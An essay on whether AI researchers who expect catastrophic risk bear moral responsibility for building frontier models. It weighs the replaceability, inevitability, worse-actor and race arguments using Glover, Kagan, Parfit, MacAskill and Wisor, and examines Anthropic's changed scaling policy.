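# Individual moral responsibility of AI researchers and the argument that they have no choice but to build

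## What it means to say researchers have no choice

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton laid much of the foundation for modern artificial intelligence with his research on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data. In spring 2023 he resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, and told The New York Times (2023) that part of him now regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

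Hinton used to give a different answer. When people asked how he could work on a technology that might be dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and say that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. By 2023 he had stopped saying that. His earlier answer at least acknowledged that he had a choice, while his newer one comes close to denying that he had a meaningful one. People who build advanced AI while expecting that it may do great harm now make much the same defence. Whether it is sound depends partly on moral philosophy and partly on how AI companies hire and compete.

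### Who builds advanced AI, and what they expect

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. These companies have more capable models in-house than the public can use. In September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had already begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

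Capability research makes models able to do more. Safety research aims to make them controllable and well behaved, and much of it goes into alignment, which means trying to get a model to pursue what its makers intend. The two overlap. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic point out that more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, though the lapses can do more damage. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that September that "insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their own successors, which requires very capable AIs. So the question partly applies to safety researchers at frontier developers too. Still, "no choice" is mainly a capability researcher's defence, because capability research is the work that brings the danger closer.

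Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. In the same post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes, he said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI that surpasses the smartest humans) and was not clearly on track to get one. His estimate concerns future systems. MyJoyOnline reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that may soon be able to improve itself.

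No one can check a number like that, and critics quoted by Axios suspect the companies of talking up how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations. But Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. Hinton said that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Marks adds that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more worried.

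When judging a researcher, what they believe about the danger matters at least as much as whether Hubinger's number is right. An engineer who thinks the danger is a fantasy may be badly mistaken, but doesn't need the excuse that somebody else would have done the work. That excuse matters to someone who thinks Hubinger is roughly right and works on a bigger model anyway.

### Four claims in one phrase

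"We have no choice" can mean at least four things:

- It will happen anyway. Applied to a single job, this is the replaceability argument: refusing changes nothing, because someone else will do the work. Applied to the whole technology, it is the inevitability argument: people will build it whatever any one person, company or country decides.
- Someone worse would do it. This is the worse-actor argument: one should do the harmful thing oneself, because a less careful person would otherwise do it with worse results.
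- Whoever stops loses. Developers are in a race, a contest in which each gains by being first and can go faster by taking less care, so a company that halts falls behind its rivals.
- I can't afford to refuse. A salary, a block of shares, a visa or a career is at stake.

Marks combines several of these in one sentence, writing that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are in a race with less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. This may well describe their motives accurately, but evaluating it as an argument requires assessing the four claims separately, since any one of them can be true while the other three are false.

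Ruth, an invented researcher, designs training runs at a frontier developer and thinks Hubinger's figure is about right. Two hundred other people could do her job as well as she does, and all of them are as careful as she is. If she resigns, one of them replaces her within a month and the model is released on the same day it would have been if she had stayed. Her employer has no close rival, and she has savings and other job offers. Of the claims on the list, only "it will happen anyway" is true of her.

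Suppose Ruth still has savings and there are still no rivals, but she now decides which models are too dangerous to release, and her only possible successor would release them all. If she left, someone worse would take her place. But the result is not inevitable, because it depends on who has her job.

"Whoever stops loses" can be true even when a researcher could prevent the harm by leaving. Ruth's employer might have a rival that is just as careful and sells much the same products, so the company would lose its customers if it halted work for six months. But both companies might also be stuck on a technical problem that only Ruth is close to solving. If she quit, nobody could replace her, and nobody would build the dangerous system for years.

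In the final case, there is no rival and Ruth is still irreplaceable, but her work visa lapses the day she resigns and the company's insurance pays for her sick child's treatment. She has too much to lose by refusing, even though whether the system gets built depends on her decision.

The cases also show a tension between the two claims that people most often conflate. Ruth's counterfactual difference is the gap between what happens if she acts and what would have happened if she had not. "It will happen anyway" requires that difference to be zero, while "someone worse would do it" requires it to be large and to favour her staying. A person can hold both only by saying that somebody is bound to build the system but that how carefully they build it is still open. Marks's wording fits that position. However, a researcher who relies on the worse-actor argument can no longer say "it makes no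 difference what I do".

### Justification or excuse

Hinton called his remark an excuse. Philosophers use that word more narrowly than he did, largely because of J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). In Austin's account, a person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was bad, while a person who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but accepts only partial responsibility, or none. If you dropped the tea-tray, saying that an emotional storm was about to break out would be a justification, and saying that there was a wasp would be an excuse. On what Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, calls the standard view, a person has a full excuse when the act was wrong but the person is not at all culpable for it. An excuse can also be partial, lessening blame without removing it.

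"Someone worse would do it" is a justification. As in the emotional storm, the act prevents something worse. If this is true of Ruth, and the gain outweighs the harm she helps to do, then she is right to stay and there is nothing to forgive. The defence of necessity in criminal law is closely similar. H2O's *Duress*, a chapter in an open law casebook, classes necessity as a justification and duress as an excuse.

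"It will happen anyway" is harder to classify. Hinton did not suggest that anyone had pushed him or deceived him. His remark implies that the world is no worse for his having done the work, which is a reason for calling the work permissible. In Austin's terms, then, "the normal excuse" would be a justification, if it works at all. It can also be read as a true excuse, which admits that the work was bad but largely denies responsibility for it. That reading needs a further account of why a free and well-informed person should not answer for what he did.

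Hinton does have a more ordinary excuse, which is ignorance. CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thought of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that in December 2024 he said he felt no "guilty regret", meaning the regret of someone who knew at the time that they shouldn't be doing it. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, though he wished he had thought about safety earlier. For most of his career he had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off, or further. Bruno's stock example of ignorance is a host who sweetens a friend's coffee without knowing that the sugar contains poison. A researcher who joins a frontier developer today and agrees with Hubinger is closer to a host who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the sugar is poisoned. That researcher can't plead ignorance, so their defence depends far more on the claim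 that they have no choice.

"I can't afford to refuse" is an excuse of duress. Bruno describes a grocer, Dudley, whom gangsters threaten to beat up unless he fires a good employee and hires one of their relatives. Dudley gives in. The usual verdict is that he acted wrongly but shouldn't be blamed. Bruno doubts that it is so simple, arguing that threats can bear directly on what a person ought to do. For duress to be purely an excuse, the threat must be serious enough to remove all blame but not serious enough to make the firing permissible. On either view, the size of the threat and the size of the harm both matter. Austin noted that we may plead inadvertence when we tread on a snail, but not when we tread on a baby. A lost salary looks small beside a one-in-ten chance of everyone's death, and the financial cost is not always too much to bear. Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher, quit Anthropic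 over safety that September, two months before his first shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ruth, with her visa and her sick child, has a much better excuse than a colleague who would only be less rich.

The remaining claim, "whoever stops loses", describes a company's predicament before it describes any employee's. Whether it offers a justification or only an excuse depends on what losing means. If it means that a less careful rival would get to the dangerous system first, the claim is the worse-actor argument on a larger scale and would be a justification. If it means lost revenue, the claim describes only commercial pressure, which is at best a partial excuse. That pressure is real. Anthropic was reportedly aiming that autumn for a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But Marks is right to list commercial incentives separately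 from the fear of worse rivals, because the two don't excuse or justify the same things.

The difference between a justification and an excuse also matters when a researcher is deciding what to do. On Sunday night, Ruth may wonder whether it is right to go in on Monday and build the model. A justification would answer her question, but on the standard view an excuse would not, because expecting people to blame her less afterwards is no reason to do something wrong.

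### Three senses of responsibility

Austin wrote that a person who pleads "no choice" has an excuse or a justification and yet "may accept responsibility". Both can be true because the word "responsibility" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson retells in *Responsibility* before turning to scientists and engineers. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, but he got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but he is morally responsible for the deaths.

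Three of the senses matter for AI researchers. The first is having caused something, which even a storm can do. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash but may not be to blame for it. The second is being to blame, which typically requires that the person could understand and control what they were doing, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. The third is having a duty to do something now, which can exist without any past fault. For example, the law may require a company to pay for the harm a defective product did even though the company did everything possible to make the product safe.

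Hinton's case shows how much a person's causal role, blame and present duty can differ. In 2012 he and two students built an image-recognising network that led to much of what followed in AI, so he is one of the causes of today's AI, even if other scientists were ready to do the same. It is doubtful how much he is to blame, given what he believed at the time. But he may have a strong duty now, since he understands the technology and people listen to him, and he left Google so that he could speak.

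The size of a project makes the first two senses harder to apply. Johnson points out that engineers on large projects, which include frontier models, often work on pieces of something that none of them fully understands. It can be hard to say afterwards what any one of them caused or should have foreseen. This is less of a problem for the duty to act now, because Ruth can ask what she should do next without working out her share of some past harm. She still has that duty if she cannot resign. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, and they did not have to quit to sign it.

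### Four positions

People who take the danger seriously have reached four conclusions about what a researcher should do. Some hold that taking the job is permissible because one researcher's refusal changes nothing, since someone else will do the same work about as well and about as soon. Others think that a careful person ought to build so that a less careful one does not build first. A third group says the researcher should refuse whatever others do, because knowingly taking part in a grave wrong makes a person complicit in it even when their own part changes nothing. Still others believe that no researcher or company can end the race by stopping alone, so each has a duty to work for a halt that binds them all.

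## The argument that one researcher's refusal changes nothing

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover published *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a paper about the excuse that Hinton later called normal. It begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

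Glover worries that if this excuse works, it works for almost anything. There is always someone willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer. Few of us would take the excuse seriously from them, yet he finds it very hard to fault, especially for people who judge choices mainly by their consequences. Applied to Ruth and her 200 possible replacements, it goes like this:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
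2. If Ruth refuses to build the model, someone else will do the same work, just as well and just as soon.
3. So things are no worse if Ruth does the work herself.
4. So it is not wrong for Ruth to do it.

The first line is a strict form of consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. Many people reject it, and Glover discusses an alternative he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, which says that evil may come into the world, but it should not come through me. But he sides with the consequentialists, so he has to look for the mistake between the second line and the third.

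### Small shares

"Someone else will do it" is easy to confuse with the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover answers the second excuse by distinguishing two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a sharp line between two outcomes, as in an election, where one more vote makes no difference to the outcome unless it changes who wins. A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference that people can notice. If you leave a heater on during a power shortage, your whole community may lose electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Nobody notices the loss, but it is real and grows with each person who does the same.

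To show that unnoticeable harms count, Glover imagines a village where 100 unarmed people are eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they plan to do it again, but some of them now feel guilty. One bandit points out that nobody would miss a single bean from a bowl of 100, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit has made a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they have again taken all the food.

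Glover's principle of divisibility avoids the absurd conclusion that the second raid was harmless. Under this principle, when harm is a matter of degree and 100 acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. Each bandit is therefore responsible for the loss of one lunch, as he was the week before.

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose 365 equally productive researchers together bring a dangerous model forward by a year, so that each one's share is a day. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes for an ethics class, records a student's objection that a share can be real and still be too small to make anyone a wrongdoer. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, but no one adds much. That may be a good defence for a driver, but it is a poor one for a researcher who agrees with Hubinger. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of killing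 eight billion people, bringing it forward by a day takes away 800 million days of life on average. That is about 27,000 lives of eighty years each, before subtracting whatever good the model does.

### When the outcome is fixed

Suppose a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village and will step in if any of the others stays at home. A bandit who stays at home can truthfully say that he didn't eat anyone's lunch, but all 10,000 beans are still gone. Ruth is in his position. We can still calculate her share of the finished model, but it no longer measures how much better off the world would be without her work.

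Glover accepts that divisibility has limits. If you are the only person in the country who ignores an appeal to save electricity, and you know that your heater alone will never cause a cut that anyone notices, he is inclined to say that you have done no harm. You would have done some if enough other people had ignored it too. He sees no paradox in this, because the harm an act does can depend on what other people do.

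Glover doesn't think it helps to answer the weapons scientist with the common question "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair description of what the scientist does must include the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if the scientist refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepts, the weapons programme is no further along than if one of them had refused and the next person had taken the job. Following a cruder test that ignores what others will do would sometimes be disastrous. For example, one country in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone because the world would be better if all of them disarmed.

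Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) goes further than Glover and rejects the idea of shares altogether. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares would credit each with five lives. The fifth person would then seem justified in staying to help, even if they could have saved someone else who would otherwise die, which is obviously what they should have done. In Kagan's view, belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that a person's own act did any.

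Kagan would still condemn the bandits, but for a different reason. He doesn't believe that a series of truly unnoticeable changes can add up to a noticeable one. He imagines a man wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current slightly. With no switches on, the man will say he isn't in pain, and with all of them on, he will say he is. At some point his answer must change, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel. By the same logic, at least one of the stolen beans mattered, and each thief risked taking it.

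Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders. But a shopper who has no idea how many chickens the butcher will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order. Each order means suffering for 25 birds, so the expected harm of buying a chicken is one bird's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

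This is a serious problem for a researcher who is only fairly sure that someone would replace her. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 99% chance that her resignation would change nothing and a 1% chance that it would delay the model by 100 days. The expected delay is one day, and the expected number of lives at stake is the same as in the example of the 365 researchers. To rely on the argument, Ruth would need to be far more certain about her company's hiring than most people can be.

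But Kagan admits that his reply no longer works if she is certain. He imagines that reliable informants tell a shopper that 66 other people will buy chickens today and that the butcher orders only at exact multiples of 25. The shopper's chicken will be the 67th, so no order depends on it. A consequentialist then has no objection to buying it, apart from its effect on other people's behaviour.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) inspired Kagan's paper, thought it was a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued that even if an act harms no one, it may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

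This seems to be the strongest reply to Ruth, because it doesn't require her to make a difference. But Parfit also has to say who belongs to the set. If the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have survived, yet Astaire is innocent. So Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose that the model would have failed only if Ruth and all 200 potential replacements had refused to work on it. Then she may belong to such a group, provided that being ready to take the job counts as an act. But if the company's directors could have cancelled the model alone, they are the smallest group, and Ruth isn't in it. On this wording, a hired killer would also escape blame if his boss had another killer on call, so it can't be a complete account of who acts wrongly. Parfit shows that "I made no difference"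 is not enough to clear anyone, but he doesn't show that every replaceable employee acts wrongly.

In a newer reply, Gunnemyr (2021) argues in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that an act can make a bad outcome more secure even if the outcome would have happened without it. An outcome is more secure when more would have to change to prevent it. If Ruth is in the pool, 201 people have to refuse for her post to stay empty, but if she isn't, only 200 do. For Gunnemyr, that can be a reason for her to refuse. But this reason depends on some real possibility that the outcome won't occur, so it doesn't apply if the model will be built whatever anyone does.

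### What a refusal still changes

A replacement who does identical work makes up for only one effect of Ruth's refusal. Glover thinks his scientist's argument, "If I don't do it, someone else will," is mistaken because it shows only that the weapons research will go ahead, not that the total consequences will be the same.

The scientist who refuses can instead do useful work that the other applicants might not have looked for. He may also influence colleagues who respect him, since taking the job would make weapons work look a little more respectable and refusing on principle would make it look less so. He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can without being sacked, he has to keep up a lie for years, and Glover doubts that he can confine dishonesty to one part of his life. He may also come to despise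 himself, even if he still believes his reasons were good.

Ruth's refusal could have any of these effects, even if someone replaces her immediately. But Glover doesn't claim that side effects always favour refusing. He imagines a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family, little money and hardly any chance of finding another job, let alone a useful one. For that scientist, the side effects might favour taking the job.

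Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. A small party that gains votes begins to look capable of winning, so it attracts more. No voter would notice whether a party had received 8,341,692 or 8,341,691 votes at the last election, but Glover applies the principle of divisibility here too and gives each vote a share of the credit for a spiral it helps to start. But no one knows in advance where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow.

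Spirals matter for Ruth because the number of people ready to replace her depends on what they think of the job, which may depend on what people like her do. If she leaves, 200 candidates might become 199, which would still be plenty. But if each departure makes the next one easier, the assumption she relies on today, that there is always someone else, may be false in a few years. A spiral can also run the other way, because when a respected researcher joins a frontier developer, others may decide that working there must be all right.

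The excuse can also spread. Glover considers the objection that his view would do great harm if everyone believed it, since most people don't reason very carefully and tend to favour themselves. They would apply "it's permissible if it makes no difference" to whatever they already wanted to do. He replies that people can learn about spirals and are not as dim as the objection implies. He recalls that people with no interest in philosophy understood the joke in an anti-litter poster, which showed scraps of paper raining down, each with a speech bubble explaining that it would make no difference by itself.

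Glover's last reply is that a morality can be consistent even if it sometimes requires its followers to keep it secret. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had reached the same conclusion about utilitarianism, and added that this conclusion should probably stay secret too. Secrecy might work for a lone scientist, but it is too late to keep the excuse secret in AI, because Hinton gave it to a newspaper. If Ruth's possible successors have heard the excuse and believe it, each of them is more willing to take her job because the others are willing, so the excuse helps create the replacements it relies on.

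### Counting the replacement

So far Ruth's replacement has been certain and identical to her, but neither has to be true. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country, where she would save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, a slightly worse doctor might take it and save nine. The difference she makes would then be one life a week, though it seems natural to count all ten.

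For a researcher, the reasoning fits into a short formula:

D = C − r·C′

A researcher's counterfactual difference to how far the technology advances is D = C − rC′, where C is the advance their own work would bring, r is the chance that the employer fills the post if they refuse, and C′ is the advance the replacement would bring. Suppose a researcher, Ruth, would advance the model by ten units and her replacement would advance it by nine. If the replacement is certain to take over, D is 10 − 9, or 1. If there is only an even chance that the employer fills the post, D is 10 − 4.5, or 5.5. D is zero only if C equals rC′, as when an equally good replacement is certain. If the replacement is enough better than Ruth that rC′ exceeds C, D is negative, and she slows the technology down by staying.

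This formula leaves out most of what Glover cared about, including what Ruth would do with her time if she refused, how her choice would affect her colleagues, and what her replacement would otherwise be doing. For example, if her replacement leaves a job in safety research to take the post, her refusal could do harm that D doesn't measure.

MacAskill also applies replaceability to harmful jobs. In his example, Sophie takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to good causes. Someone else would have taken the job and produced at least as much carbon dioxide, so no one is worse off because of her, and her donations help people. He thinks it would be perverse to prefer a harmless job that paid much less. He gives Oskar Schindler as a real example. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the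 money to save 1,200 Jews.

Only part of this argument applies to a capability researcher. MacAskill is comparing careers for people who want to do as much good as possible, and his argument relies heavily on Sophie's donations. A researcher who keeps her salary can claim only that she leaves no one worse off. MacAskill also refuses to defend "reprehensible" careers, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard, which he distinguishes from merely "controversial" ones, such as some work in the arms industry. He gives weight to whether the worker intends the harm or only foresees it. By that standard, Ruth's job is controversial, since she doesn't want her model to kill anyone. But if she is right about the danger, she is risking far more deaths than any hit man, so neither category fits her case well.

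The people who popularised the argument have since grown more cautious about it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, explains that it now gives the idea less weight. One reason is that employers often leave a skilled job empty when the best candidate turns it down, because there is no suitable substitute, which means a low r in the formula. 80,000 Hours also lists ignoring a job's direct harm as one of two common misuses of the argument. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder, wrote in a comment on Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that people often misuse replaceability to conclude that their net direct impact in a harmful career is zero.

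### If someone is bound to build it

The inevitability argument appears to make this arithmetic unnecessary, because if it is sound, it may not seem to matter how good Ruth's replacement is.

The three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, have made a forceful case that the technology is coming. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives ensure that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain choosing a course. In their view, barriers can only delay the stream's arrival.

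Proponents of this argument mainly cite the fact that inventors often independently arrive at the same idea at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Separate societies have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years and yet had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

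Barnett and colleagues also discuss technologies that people have restrained. They argue that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power because coal, gas and oil could do the same job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. They admit that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but reply that it has been possible for only about a generation and would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. They expect AI that can replace workers to give its owners a large advantage quickly, leaving any country that renounces it far behind.

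The cases of simultaneous invention are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, the world would have had the telephone almost as soon. But these cases are weaker evidence that nobody could stop a technology, because in each one several people were trying to invent it and nobody was seriously trying to prevent them. The reply about cloning also makes the theory hard to test, since whenever people turn down a technology, the theory's defenders can say it is too early to tell.

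Even if someone will build AI that can do every job, it could still matter who builds it, when, and how. Similarly, a poisoner is responsible for killing someone even though the victim would have died eventually.

The Mechanize founders think that timing matters. They accept that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, and they want to hurry because they expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. If a year's delay matters because people would die waiting for a cure, it also matters if the same technology might kill them. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable, which would be pointless if those engineers made no difference to its speed. They also estimate that GPT-4 arrived about two years after enough computing power for it became available, which is a long time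 for a researcher who thinks that safety research is behind.

People who expect a technology to arrive can still disagree about how to build it. Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can steer which technologies come first. If he is right, researchers could try to develop better ways of controlling AI before they make it more capable. *Water Above the Ocean* also takes a technological determinist view, but expresses alarm at what the Mechanize founders welcome. It argues that once governments no longer depended on their citizens' labour, citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness. Believing that a technology is inevitable doesn't commit anyone to thinking it will be good or to helping build it.

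The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs suggests that it matters who develops a technology first. The Aztecs may have been on the same technological path as the Spanish, but the Spanish already had guns, steel swords and ships that could cross an ocean. Two years after Cortés arrived, he and his local allies had conquered the Aztec capital.

To get from "someone will build it" to "my refusal changes nothing", Ruth would also have to show that the date, the amount of care and the identity of the builder are all fixed. She would then be relying again on the second line of the original argument, that someone else will do the same work just as well and just as soon. A theory about the whole course of technology can't establish that, because it depends on who would get her job and what they would do with it.

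## The argument for building so that someone worse does not

If the scientist in Glover's paper turns down the weapons job, someone just as good takes it. In 1973, two years before that paper, the philosopher Bernard Williams told a similar story in which the replacement is worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, with a family to support and few other prospects. A laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons offers him a good job. George objects to such weapons, but he learns that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the work with great zeal.

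A consequentialist will tell George to take the job, because his family gets an income and the laboratory gets a reluctant chemist instead of an eager one. The formula for counterfactual difference, D = C − rC′, supports this advice if the laboratory is likely enough to hire the other chemist when George declines. Suppose George would advance the weapons by four units (C) and the other chemist by ten (C′). If the laboratory is certain to hire the other chemist, r is 1 and D is 4 − 10, or −6, so George slows the weapons' development by taking the job. If r is 0.4, taking the job makes no difference to the weapons on average, and if r is lower, it speeds up their development.

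Williams told the story because he thought this way of reasoning ignored George's integrity. Still, George can claim to prevent some harm, which is a better defence than that of Glover's scientist, who could claim only that he did none.

### Permissible but still objectionable

The philosopher Scott Wisor analysed cases like George's in *The Moral Problem of Worse Actors* (2014). In these cases, as he defines them, a reasonably decent person is considering an act that would ordinarily be wrong. She can easily and reliably foresee that if she doesn't do it, a worse person will, with much worse results. Only one of them can do it at any given time.

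Companies can face the same problem. Talisman Oil, a Canadian company, was a minority partner in an oil venture whose revenue helped Sudan's government fight a civil war. When human rights campaigners pressured Talisman, it sold its stake to an Indian company that cared less about such pressure and was less likely to insist on good labour and environmental practices. The oil kept flowing, and Canada's government, which had regularly pressed Sudan over human rights, lost influence there.

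Wisor rejects the two simplest answers, absolute moral rules and strict consequentialism. An absolute rule would forbid George to make weapons, whatever anyone else does. But if his refusal foreseeably leads to a new chemical weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people, it is hard to believe that he should give those deaths no weight. Against strict consequentialism, Wisor imagines a commander with orders to massacre 1,000 innocent villagers. If he refuses, his deputy will kill the same 1,000 people and break one other person's finger. If only consequences count, the commander must lead the massacre to spare that person's finger, which is absurd.

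Wisor gives weight both to the wrongness of the act and to what the worse person would do. As the gap between the two outcomes grows, the act becomes permissible and may eventually become a duty, though Wisor holds that the most horrendous acts can never be a duty. The gap counts for less when it is uncertain that a worse actor will step in, but even a 40% chance can matter if enough is at stake. Wisor doesn't say how large the gap must be.

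Wisor thinks that the act remains objectionable even when it is permissible. George has a justification, but he is still helping to make weapons that nobody should make. The reasons against doing so still apply and leave him with further duties. In ordinary self-defence, by contrast, the attacker has given up the right not to be hurt, and the victim has nothing to make up for.

### What George and Ruth would owe

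Wisor groups these duties under integrity, expressive responsibility, regulatory responsibility and compensatory responsibility. They apply most directly to the version of Ruth who decides which models are too dangerous to release, and whose only possible successor would release them all.

Wisor takes integrity to mean staying faithful to all of one's serious commitments, including the ones that lose out in a particular decision. George can keep his integrity if he takes the job reluctantly, but he loses it if he accepts every promotion, collects ever larger bonuses and then moves to a worse weapons maker. To keep hers, Ruth would have to turn something down occasionally. If she would have stayed no matter who her successor was, preventing something worse isn't her real reason for staying.

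Expressive responsibility requires George to tell people that the work is objectionable and what he would prefer instead. This is partly a matter of honesty, but it also gives his friends a standard to judge him by later. If Ruth thinks no company should yet be building models like hers, she should say so in public, even if it embarrasses her employer.

Regulatory responsibility requires Ruth to do her own work as safely as she can and to hold her colleagues to the same standard. Wisor adds that some professionals may have to undermine the harmful project, though Glover's worry about years of deceit applies here too. Ruth must also help to create rules that would spare the next person her dilemma, which means supporting laws that bind every developer, including her employer. If the state bans a weapon, for example, a chemist no longer has to wonder how quickly a rival would make it.

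Compensatory responsibility is the hardest kind to apply to AI. Wisor suggests that George might give part of his income to charities that help survivors of war. Ruth could do something similar for people who lose money to AI-assisted fraud. But if AI kills everyone, there will be no one left to compensate. She can fund work that makes extinction less likely, but she can't make amends if her judgement turns out to be wrong. The argument for her staying therefore has to be stronger than it would be for a harm she could partly repair.

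Ruth would still have some duties if she refused. Wisor thinks a company leaving a country like Sudan should publicly condemn the government and may owe some compensation to the people it leaves with a worse successor. If Ruth resigns, she should at least warn people about what her successor is likely to do.

### Anthropic's case for building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the question of whether to work in AI at all "haunting". He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Since many companies and countries could build powerful AI, he thinks how they do it matters enormously.

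Anthropic also hopes to change how its competitors behave through what it calls a "race to the top", which Anthropic (2026) describes as competition that gives companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. In October 2026, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's defence of the strategy. Amodei said, among other examples, that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away companies under Chinese state control.

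Anthropic's main tool for this was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Futurism quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

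Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a worse-actor argument for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The July 2026 edition keeps the same reasoning.

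The announcement gave three more practical reasons. First, tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards the old policy would have required. For example, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

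Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. A pause might make Anthropic look deluded and help those rivals raise money and recruit. He also found that the old commitment distorted the company's risk assessments. Everyone knew that declaring a model too dangerous could force Anthropic to stop, which created enormous pressure to find that it wasn't. Karnofsky doesn't think his colleagues gave in to that pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

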